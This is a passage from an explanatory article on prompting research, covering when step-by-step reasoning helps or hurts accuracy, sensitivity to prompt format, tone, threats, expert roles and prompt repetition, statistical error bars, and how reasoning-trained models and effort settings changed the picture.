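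Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, which a computer program could solve, such as sorting words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, average accuracy rose from 45.5% with direct answers to 56.9% with written steps. On all other tasks, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when the newer method wins, so the true average gains could be smaller, and the 0.7-point gain on other tasks could nearly disappear.

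Outside the three categories, the largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, which the survey had counted as mixed. Several of the other exceptions also contain some logic or calculation. Each item in Moral Scenarios, a part of MMLU, contains two separate questions whose answers the model must combine. A few gains are harder to explain. One was on rating the quality of conversations, but that dataset is private, and two papers on grading essays found no gain.

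Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 20 datasets. The table gives average accuracy over 14 models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Type of task | Direct answer (%) | With written steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
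| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The mathematics row understates the gain on mathematics because it includes GPQA, a science benchmark on which every model scored close to guessing with either prompt. Without GPQA, GPT-4o's gain in this row would be 36.5 points instead of 26.8. Adding worked examples to the prompts changed the size of some gains but almost never changed which datasets gained.

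"Soft reasoning" covers questions that rest on common sense but need more than a simple inference. The gains averaged in this row vary widely by task. GPT-4o's score rose from 70.8% to 87.6% on short murder mysteries, which are built on a simple logical rule that the culprit must have a motive, a means and an opportunity. On assigning people to teams, it rose only from 63.6% to 64.0%. Sprague and colleagues therefore treat symbolic reasoning as a matter of degree, ranging from 12 × 4, which has an agreed formal system behind it, to questions such as where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day.

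MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro, account for much of the gain from step-by-step prompting on knowledge questions. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions in these benchmarks by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU. On the rest, models were almost equally accurate whether they wrote out steps or answered directly. Even in subjects such as business, the gains often came from questions that involved a calculation.

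The equals sign is a crude marker, since a response may contain one only because the model happened to calculate. It shows where the gains were, but a user can't always use it to predict gains before seeing the response.

### Why a solver does better

Solving a word problem takes a plan and its execution. For the bakery problem, the plan could be a two-line program:

`rolls = 23 * 17`
`left = rolls - 286`

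Execution means working out that the first line gives 391 and the second 105. To find out which part benefits from written steps, Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan, then tested three ways of completing it. In one, the model gave the answer immediately after the plan. In another, it worked through the plan step by step. In the third, external software ran the plan, with a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automated theorem prover for logic.

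On many datasets, most of the gain over direct answers came from having the model write out the execution of a plan rather than from the plan itself, especially in mathematics. So the models could often set up a problem correctly but still fail to calculate the result in one go. An external program did better still in most settings, because it carries out every operation exactly, whereas a model can make a mistake at any step.

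Results on GSM8K-Hard support the same conclusion. This version of GSM8K uses larger numbers, which makes the calculation harder but leaves the plan for each problem unchanged. With written steps, GPT-4o scored 95.8% on the original and 60.3% on the harder version, compared with 58.8% and 26.0% when it answered directly. Some models may have been trained on GSM8K problems, which could explain part of the drop.

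Researchers disagree about why models fail when they work through long chains of steps in writing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the failures to attention's limited capacity. Wu and colleagues (2026), whose work it reviews, attribute them to errors that build up at a rate set by the difficulty of each step. Using a calculator would avoid the problem under either explanation.

A solver runs a plan without correcting its errors, and it can't run a plan that isn't valid code. It also needs a problem that can be translated into a formal language, which the question about the cup and the river can't be. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought a "poor (but universal)" approximation to a solver, so someone who only wants the right answer to a calculation has good reason to use the solver.

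### Where written steps lower accuracy

The losses Sprague and colleagues found were mostly small, and no feature predicted them. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for large losses by choosing six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they think in words. On three of the six, the models also did clearly worse when they wrote out steps.

The first task uses artificial grammars, which are hidden rules for generating strings of letters. The model sees 15 valid strings and must judge whether a new one follows the same rules. An invalid string differs from a valid one by a single letter. In the second task, the model sees a face and must find the same person among five pictures of people who share the same description, including hair length and eye colour. The table compares four models on both tasks. Guessing would score 50% on the first and 20%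 on the second.

| Model | Grammar, direct (%) | Grammar, with steps (%) | Faces, direct (%) | Faces, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 |

Liu and colleagues also report a 36.3-point drop on the grammar task, but it compares two different models. On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%. The 23.1-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence of what written steps do, because the model stays the same.

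The third task is to learn labels for a list of ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the label for eight of the ten, and each vehicle has a unique licence plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get the whole list right when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. When it reasoned first, it levelled off at about eight correct labels, as if it kept applying the general rule to every vehicle. A prompt that told the model to match licence plates removed the difference. The slower learning therefore came from the strategy the model chose when it reasoned, and a user who knew the right strategy could have prevented it. On the grammar task, similar guidance helped only a little.

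The comparison with people failed on the other three tasks:

- People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction. Written steps raised GPT-4o from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of such statements, although Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.
- People judge the water level in a tilted glass better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. The five models scored between 31% and 42% with either prompt, and none of the differences was statistically significant.
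- People choose worse flats when they deliberate over a long list of features that they have to remember. Models can reread the list, and most did better with written steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% when one flat was clearly the best.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on human limitations or abilities that models don't share. Most people have little training in logic and a small working memory, while models have no experience of tilting a glass. These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues offered them after a prediction failed in half the cases. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever causes the effect in people.

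To test whether psychology was a better guide than chance, they compared 50 results from their six tasks with 100,000 random samples of 50 from Sprague and colleagues' results. None of the random samples had a larger average drop. This supports using psychology to find failures, but less strongly than it seems, because many of the 50 results come from different models doing the same task and so aren't independent.

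The effect in humans also appears weaker than the original experiments suggested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an attempt by 31 laboratories to repeat the experiment on faces. Describing a face immediately after seeing it lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, compared with 22 to 25 in the original studies. The effect was close to its original size only when the laboratories used the original timing. The models had no comparable delay, so their losses may have a different cause.

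### Unequal computation

Sprague and colleagues concede that writing out steps uses more computation than answering directly. They also concede that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by combining direct answers to several versions of the prompt.

Outside mathematics and logic, comparing the methods at equal budgets makes written steps look worse. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o scored 86.5% when it wrote an average of about 1,100 characters before its answer, and 87.3% when it answered directly. Giving direct answers the same budget could only raise their score.

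For mathematics, spending the extra computation in another way probably would not have produced the same gain. Wei and colleagues' test with dots suggests this, although each row of dots was only as long as an equation and therefore shorter than a full chain of thought. A vote over repeated direct answers probably wouldn't match the gain either. Sprague and colleagues had each model choose the most probable token every time, and for a short answer, a vote over repeated samples would usually return much the same result. Varying the prompt could help more, but it would have to help enormously to match Llama 3.1 8B's gain on GSM8K. A direct test would be stronger evidence than this argument, but Sprague and colleagues did not include one.

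### Multiple-choice tests

Many of the tests outside mathematics are multiple choice, which could hide a benefit from step-by-step prompting. A model may recognise the best option without reasoning, or look for a way to justify one of the options instead of working out the answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models often did the latter on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what another person believes or intends. Making the models reason first and match the result to an option afterwards reduced the problem.

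The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because BIG-Bench Hard was also multiple choice in Sprague and colleagues' runs, and written steps raised accuracy on it a great deal. They also tried two datasets without answer options. One of them, MuSiQue, asks for short answers to questions that require several facts. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy was 62.4% with written steps and 63.5% without. This is a little surprising, because the example of France's capital suggests that written steps should help with linking separate facts.

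BiGGen Bench tests longer free responses, which another model grades. The step-by-step prompt asked for a plan before the response, and the grader saw only the response. On average, 72.3% of responses got a good grade with a plan and 71.5% without. The effect varied widely between models, from a gain of 12.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a loss of 23.7 for Qwen 2 7B. This test is weaker evidence than the one on MuSiQue, because a long response can contain reasoning even when nobody asks for a plan. It doesn't settle whether written steps help with essays, advice or other work that has no short answer.

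### Newer models

Studies from 2026 find the same unevenness in models that reason by default. These studies mostly vary the amount of built-in reasoning instead of adding a sentence to the prompt, so they aren't direct replications of the earlier experiments.

*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped when a question depended on what a speaker meant rather than the literal words. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on some that depended on which part of a sentence a word applies to. A suggested explanation is that the model sometimes started with the right answer and abandoned it after further reasoning. On the theory-of-mind tasks, models also failed more often when they thought longer. Limiting the number of thinking tokens helped, which suggests that some of the extra thinking did harm. The correlation alone would not show this,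 because it could arise if models think longer about harder questions.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the grammar result to social bias. Tests of implicit bias may measure associations that a model has absorbed from statistical patterns, much as it absorbs the rules of an artificial grammar. If so, reasoning should change the scores on both kinds of test. Reasoning did reduce measured bias, but only in some cases, and the experiments showed important limits to the theory. A lower bias score is better, so the same tendency that lowers a model's accuracy on grammars could be useful here.

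## What examples, wording, roles and formatting change

Many prompting tips change the examples, layout, tone or order of a prompt without adding any reasoning. In controlled tests, most of these changes move average accuracy by a few points at most. There are three main exceptions: layout can matter a great deal when a program scores the answers, threats sharply lower the accuracy of some models, and repeating the whole prompt helps many models that answer directly.

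### Worked examples and layout

Even without written reasoning, a worked example can show the model which answers are allowed and what form they should take, such as a single letter instead of a sentence. Using examples also gives the tester more choices to make. Changing only the order of the examples moved one model's MMLU score by 34 points in Verma's test, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

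In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prompt's layout matters when the wording stays the same. Their program, FormatSpread, treats a prompt as a series of fields, such as `Passage: <text>` and `Answer: <text>`, each with a label, a separator and a place for the text. It varies the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of labels and the way options are numbered, such as (A) or [A].

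In one study, researchers tried ten random prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the worked examples and their order fixed. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B on one task. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the problem, and no layout was good for every model. The researchers also compared the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights. When one led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time. Comparing two models in a single layout can therefore give the wrong ranking.

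Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by checking which permitted option the model assigned the highest probability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scoring methods exaggerate the effect of a prompt's form. They gave seven newer models 12 paraphrased templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when scored by option probabilities. When another model judged whether Gemma's written responses were right, accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across them.

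Rankings also became more stable. For four models with published weights, the average correlation between different templates' rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary.

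So the large format effects partly reflect the difficulty of scoring answers automatically, as in the last run of the bakery example. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented, but figures such as the 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B come from models released in 2023. People who read a current model's answers in a chat window have less reason to worry about formatting details such as colons and capital letters.

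### Telling an effect from noise

A gap of 76 points is hard to mistake for luck, but most tests of wording find differences of a few points. To judge these, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

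The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole larger set. For a model that scores 60% on 198 questions,

√(0.6 × 0.4/198) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 53% to 67%. A two-point improvement on this test amounts to four questions, so in a single run it is very weak evidence that a prompt is better.

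Testers often respond by running the test again. This helps with one of two sources of noise. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Repeated runs average out that variation, but they can't show how the model would do on other questions. With K runs per question, the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, is

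(V + W/K)/n

Here V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and W measures how much its answers to the same question vary. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 198 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points after one run and 2.1 points after 100. More runs would barely reduce the error further, so the tester would need more questions to lower it.

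Making the model always choose its most probable token doesn't solve the problem either. It removes the variation between runs, but the model then gets each question always right or always wrong. In a true-or-false version of the example, this triples V, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Comparing two prompts on the same questions helps more, because a hard question usually lowers both scores. The tester then needs to look only at the questions where the results differ. Suppose two prompts differ on ten of the 198 questions, with the new one right on seven and the old one right on three, so the new prompt leads by two points. The standard error of this paired difference is about 1.6 points, compared with 4.9 if each prompt had its own set of 198 questions. The two-point lead is still too small to be convincing, but the paired test could reliably detect a five-point difference, which the unpaired test would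 often miss.

### Politeness and rudeness

The number of questions matters when comparing prompts. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put polite or rude phrases before 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o averaged 80.8% with very polite phrases, such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The difference is equivalent to two of the 50 questions.

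The four-point gap amounts to two questions on this 50-question test. The p-values were very low, so random variation between runs was unlikely to explain the gap. But the analysis treated the ten runs as its observations, and they all used the same 50 questions, so it supported a claim about those questions rather than about questions in general.

The gap did not last, even on the same questions. A longer paper from February 2026, also called *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), reported scores of 82.2% with the very polite phrases and 82.6% with the very rude ones. Prompts with no added phrase, which had scored in the middle before, now scored lowest, at 80.4%. On 570 questions from MMLU, GPT-4o scored between 81.0% and 81.3% with each of the five original tones.

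Other tests haven't found a consistent benefit from either tone. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) used prompts at eight levels of politeness, the lowest of which ended with "you scum bag!" According to Dobariya and Kumar's summary, GPT-4 scored 76.5% at the rudest level and 75.8% at the politest, and its highest and lowest scores both came at intermediate levels. Some of the less polite prompts also gave stricter instructions about the form of the answer, so tone wasn't the only difference between them.

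In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 1,446 questions from six subjects, comparing the answers to the same questions asked in different tones. Rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout on some humanities subjects, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was largely unaffected. Most effects were no longer statistically significant when the researchers pooled the subjects.

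*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt, then counted the questions each model answered correctly in all 100 attempts, at least 90 and at least 51. Only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. When 51 correct attempts were enough, GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better with "Please", while GPT-4o did 4.0 points better with the order, though GPT-4o's difference could easily be chance.

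The instruction about answer format mattered more in this experiment. When the researchers removed a line telling the model to write "The correct answer is" before its answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1. The share that each model got right in most attempts hardly changed, so the line mainly made the models more consistent on questions they already usually got right. Part of the drop could also come from correct answers that the scoring program marked wrong because of their format.

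Tone can also change the length of a response. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts added more than 14 tokens to responses on average, which cost about $0.00017 per prompt. This matters to a company that pays for millions of responses, but longer answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

The idea of promising a model a tip came from a social media post. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested it with prompts that offered from $1 to $1,000 for a perfect response, and one in which the user refused to tip. A model has no use for money, so any effect has to come from what it learned in training. For instance, people may write more careful answers when offered a reward, and a model could reproduce that pattern. The test used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are too old for the results to be a good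 guide to current models.

More recently, Dobariya and Kumar included threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" in their tests on 570 MMLU questions, along with extreme flattery. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over ten runs.

| Model | No added phrase | Very polite | Very rude | Threat | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
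| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |

Threats made three models less accurate and the fourth slightly more accurate. GPT-5-nano lost 11 points, which is far too much to be chance on 570 questions. The 6.7-point loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also well supported, because the researchers tested it question by question. For the other three models, they again compared runs instead of questions, so the 1.3-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is much less certain than its p-value suggests.

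Dobariya and Kumar suggest that the tone of a prompt may affect how much a model reasons internally, or that hostile wording may trigger its safety training. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% across tones, which is consistent with different amounts of reasoning. But they call the explanation speculative, and outsiders can't inspect these models to check it. Whatever the mechanism, the practical case against threats is that the possible gain is about one point and the possible loss is about 11.

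Milder emotional language has very little effect on average. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. They tested three models with published weights, including DeepSeek-V3.2. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, especially in arithmetic and medicine, though results varied more on questions about social situations. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely angry", made a modest difference. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) likewise found average changes of about 2% at most.

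### Expert roles

A role prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a physicist or a tax adviser. Users hope the model will draw on patterns in such people's writing, which should be more accurate than average. But a role adds no facts, and a physics question already signals that the answer should involve physics.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether giving a model a role improves its answers. Some studies suggest that roles can improve reasoning or adapt a model to a specialist field, but Zheng and colleagues found that they don't reliably improve accuracy on factual questions. The overview also reports that results for roles based on social or demographic groups depend heavily on the wording and on how researchers evaluate the responses.

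The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. If a model solves the bakery problem as a primary-school teacher, it might explain each step and add encouragement. As an accountant, it might give one line with the figures. Both responses could give the same answer, whether 105 or 115. A study that counts correct answers would then find no effect, while one that asks readers which response they prefer could find a large effect.

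A role can also affect accuracy scores indirectly by changing the style of the response. The model may write out its working, or phrase its answer so that it is harder for a program to extract. To isolate the effect of the role, a test has to keep the amount of reasoning and the answer format the same.

The effect on style may be reason enough to assign a role. With "Explain this as a nurse would to a worried parent", a user can request a certain vocabulary, length and tone in a few words. But the role doesn't necessarily make the medical content more reliable.

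### Repeating the prompt

Because attention draws only on earlier text, a model that gets the answer options before the question cannot use the question when it processes the options. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested sending the whole prompt twice in a row, so that every part of the second copy can draw on the complete first copy.

Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on seven benchmarks. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question first and once with the options first, which made 70 tests in all. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition did significantly better in 47 tests and significantly worse in none. The researchers used a lenient threshold, p < 0.1, but an ineffective method would have produced only about seven significant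 results, split between gains and losses.

The gains were smaller when the question came before the options, as expected if the order of the text causes the problem. They were largest on two tasks that the researchers designed to show the method's strengths. On one of these, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. The list comes before the question, so the model can't count towards the 25th name until it reads the second copy.

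Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated prompt did not improve performance, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the gains from repetition. Unlike step-by-step prompting, repetition did not change the length or format of the answers. It rarely added a noticeable delay, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel.

When Leviathan and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt helped in five tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. They attribute this to chains of thought often starting by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy of it.

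Later work also found that repeating the prompt helps on average, but not on every benchmark. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, from 66.9% to 68.5% over seven benchmarks. Its score on GSM8K rose from 84.2% to 87.3%, but its score on MMLU fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repetition also doubles the memory needed to store the processed prompt and quadruples the computation for attention, which is a problem for long documents. The paper's own method repeats only the 15% of tokens that are hardest to predict from the preceding text, and it averaged 68.3%.

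Repeating only the question may not improve a model's answers. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that this neither helped nor hurt on three sets of questions, including some that come with a passage to read. If the passage appears only once, before the question, the model still has to process it without using the question to pick out what is relevant.

### What an average hides

GPT-4o got similar overall results with "Please" and "I order you", but its accuracy on some questions differed greatly between the two. Meincke and colleagues found one question that the model answered correctly 61 percentage points more often with one of the prompts, and another that it answered correctly 63 points more often with the other. Luck is not a plausible explanation for gaps this large with 100 attempts per prompt, although about two of the 198 questions would be expected to pass the paper's significance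 threshold of p < 0.01 by chance.

The average success rate stays nearly the same because the gains and losses cancel out. If a new prompt raises a model's chance of success from 30% to 90% on 20 questions and lowers it from 90% to 30% on 20 others, the average doesn't change even though the prompt has a large effect on all 40 questions.

Hua and colleagues found similar variation when people, rather than programs, checked the answers. They took 50 questions from each of six benchmarks and compared a model's answers under all 12 templates. The model answered 27% of the questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others, even though its average accuracy changed little. On GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%. Perhaps the model gives right and wrong answers nearly equal probability on such questions, so almost any change in wording can change its answer.

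To exploit these differences, a user would have to know in advance which wording suits which question. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to choose one of six emotional sentences for each question, and this gave more reliable gains than using the same sentence every time, so the best choice is partly predictable from the question. But to train the network, they had to run the model with all six sentences on many questions with known answers. Automatic searches for better wording also need questions with known answers, which someone with a single question doesn't have.

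A near-zero average is therefore a good reason to ignore general rules such as "be rude" or "always say please", though wording may still matter in particular cases. If an answer is important, the user can ask the same question in several ways, each in a new conversation. If the answers differ, the user knows not to rely on any one of them without checking. Agreement is mildly reassuring, although the model could be making the same mistake each time.

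A phrase that helped one model on one benchmark may do nothing, or do harm, on another model or benchmark. Someone who will use one prompt thousands of times, for instance to sort customer complaints, should therefore test it on their own material. They can run the old and new prompts on the same few hundred complaints and count how often each is right on the complaints that the two prompts sort differently.

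## What changed when models were trained to reason

"Let's think step by step" was once one of the most useful sentences a user could add to a prompt for a mathematics problem. Developers have since trained many models to write out the steps without being asked. OpenAI's o1 popularised these reasoning models in 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and details of how to train such a model, as Raschka recounts in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

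### From prompt to training

When a model writes out its steps, developers can train on that text. The simplest way to do this is to fine-tune a model on problems paired with worked solutions, which it learns to predict one token at a time. The model then tends to write its working before its answer, because the examples are in that order. But training requires many good solutions, and people write them slowly.

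STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, gets the solutions from the model itself:

1. The model writes a chain of thought for each of many problems with known answers.
2. A program checks the final answers and keeps the chains that reached the right one.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on those chains.
4. The improved model tries again, and the cycle repeats.

The program checks only the answer, so a chain with faulty reasoning can pass. This seems uncommon in school arithmetic, judging by the chains that Wei and colleagues read.

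Reinforcement learning also makes use of the wrong attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the version that most reasoning models use. The model writes a response y to a problem x, and a program gives a reward r(x, y) of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average reward

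J = E[r(x, y)]

Developers often add a reward for following a format, such as putting the reasoning between two markers, as *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the bakery problem and five of them reach the correct answer, 105, so the average reward is 5/8. GRPO, the standard algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with this average. A correct attempt is 3/8 above it, so training makes the tokens in that attempt more likely. A wrong attempt is 5/8 below it, so training makes its tokens less likely. If all eight attempts failed, they would have the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

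The reward doesn't specify which steps to write. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, and models occasionally do this even before reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found such checks in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's responses on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. In an example from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a model partway through its initial training identified a mistake in its own reasoning when the testers added "Wait," to the end of it.

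Developers can fine-tune a smaller model on the chains of thought of a model that reasons well, which they call distillation. *Style over Substance* (2025) found that even chains with wrong answers improved the smaller model. The smaller model seems to learn partly from the form of the reasoning, as with the swapped traces in the maze experiment.

The gains over earlier models were large. OpenAI's o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 43 percentage points on the AIME 2024 competition problems and by 22 points on GPQA Diamond, according to DeepLearning.AI's overview *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*.

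### Chat models that reason unprompted

Chat models that aren't sold as reasoning models have also begun to write out reasoning. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI cheaply, describes several recent "Instruct" models that write thousands of tokens of doubts and partial attempts before they answer.

One likely cause is training data written by reasoning models. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a thinking section. Their developers first trained them on long chains of thought, then used these unfinished models to generate data for the non-reasoning mode, according to *ChatGPT Grovels, Qwen3 Takes on DeepSeek-R1, Johnson & Johnson Reveals AI Strategy*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter.

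Maini (2025) looked for the same change in OpenAI's models. His post, listed in Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, benchmarks the rise of such reasoning in models from June 2023 to August 2025. Its title describes non-thinking models that have started "thinking out loud" and links this to a change in their training data. The title also mentions the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. When users asked ChatGPT for it, the model often offered another sea creature, such as a tropical fish, and then corrected itself mid-answer. A blogger quoted in Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* argued instead that statements followed by corrections are common in training data. The emoji answers alone are therefore weak evidence that the models were trained on reasoning.

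Unprompted reasoning spoils a common experiment, in which a tester compares a plain question with the same question plus "think step by step". Suppose a model would score 40% if it never reasoned and 55% if it always did. Without any instruction, it reasons on 80% of the questions. If reasoning helps equally on all of them, the plain prompt scores

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 55% = 52%

The instruction appears to add three points, although the reasoning itself adds 15. Comparing it with a prompt that tells the model not to reason would show the 15-point difference, but not what the instruction adds for an ordinary user, who would have got 52% without it. A tester who wants both figures has to use all three prompts and check how much the model wrote in response to each.

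### What the old instruction still adds

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts. One told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", one told it to "think step by step", and the third gave no instruction about reasoning. They tested five chat models and three reasoning models on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, asking each model every question 25 times with each prompt.

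For the chat models, the main comparison was between thinking step by step and answering directly. Thinking step by step generally raised average accuracy, by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. Step-by-step responses took 35% to 600% longer, adding 5 to 15 seconds.

Written steps also made most of these models less consistent. The number of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points, which is 34 of the 198 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points on this measure, GPT-4o didn't change significantly, and the other two models got worse. A perfect record is easy to lose. If a model is right 99% of the time on a question, its chance of being right 25 times in a row is only

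0.99^25 ≈ 78%

Occasional slips in the written steps could therefore remove many easy questions from this count while the average still rose.

Most responses contained some short reasoning even when the prompt didn't mention it. Meincke and colleagues report that asking for steps made little difference to models that already wrote them. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt that didn't mention reasoning also left out a line about the format of the answer. The first Wharton report found that removing such a line made GPT-4o less consistent.

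The three reasoning models gained little or nothing from the phrase. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini answered correctly all 25 times also fell, by 13.1 points. The phrase made responses take 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 seconds. It probably led the models to repeat or extend thinking they would have done anyway.

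All eight models have since been replaced by newer ones, and GPQA Diamond contains only multiple-choice science questions. But the results fit how reasoning models work, so there is little reason to expect the phrase to help newer models more.

### Reasoning effort settings

Users of reasoning models can now set how much the model thinks before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could either answer at once or think first, with an adjustable thinking budget (Labourdette, *The machine that writes to itself*). By 2026, named levels such as "low" and "high" were common. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family comes in three sizes, each with about five or six levels, according to Raschka.

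The setting often works by adding words to the prompt. In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) shows that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS receives the line "Reasoning: low" in its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The model is trained to write little when the prompt contains this line. DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek's models, requests maximum effort by adding a paragraph that tells the model to be "very thorough" and to test its logic against every possible case.

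This paragraph looks like an elaborate version of "think step by step". The old phrase worked because such words happened to appear with careful solutions in internet text. Developers can train a model for an effort setting, using the exact words and reasoning of the intended length. But Ronacher can inspect only open models, so his account of how closed ones handle effort is partly conjecture.

For a time, users could also control the setting by typing a phrase. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic recommended using the word "think" to trigger extended thinking, a tip that the programmer Simon Willison highlighted. The word switched on a feature of the product, so it wouldn't necessarily have the same effect in another company's model.

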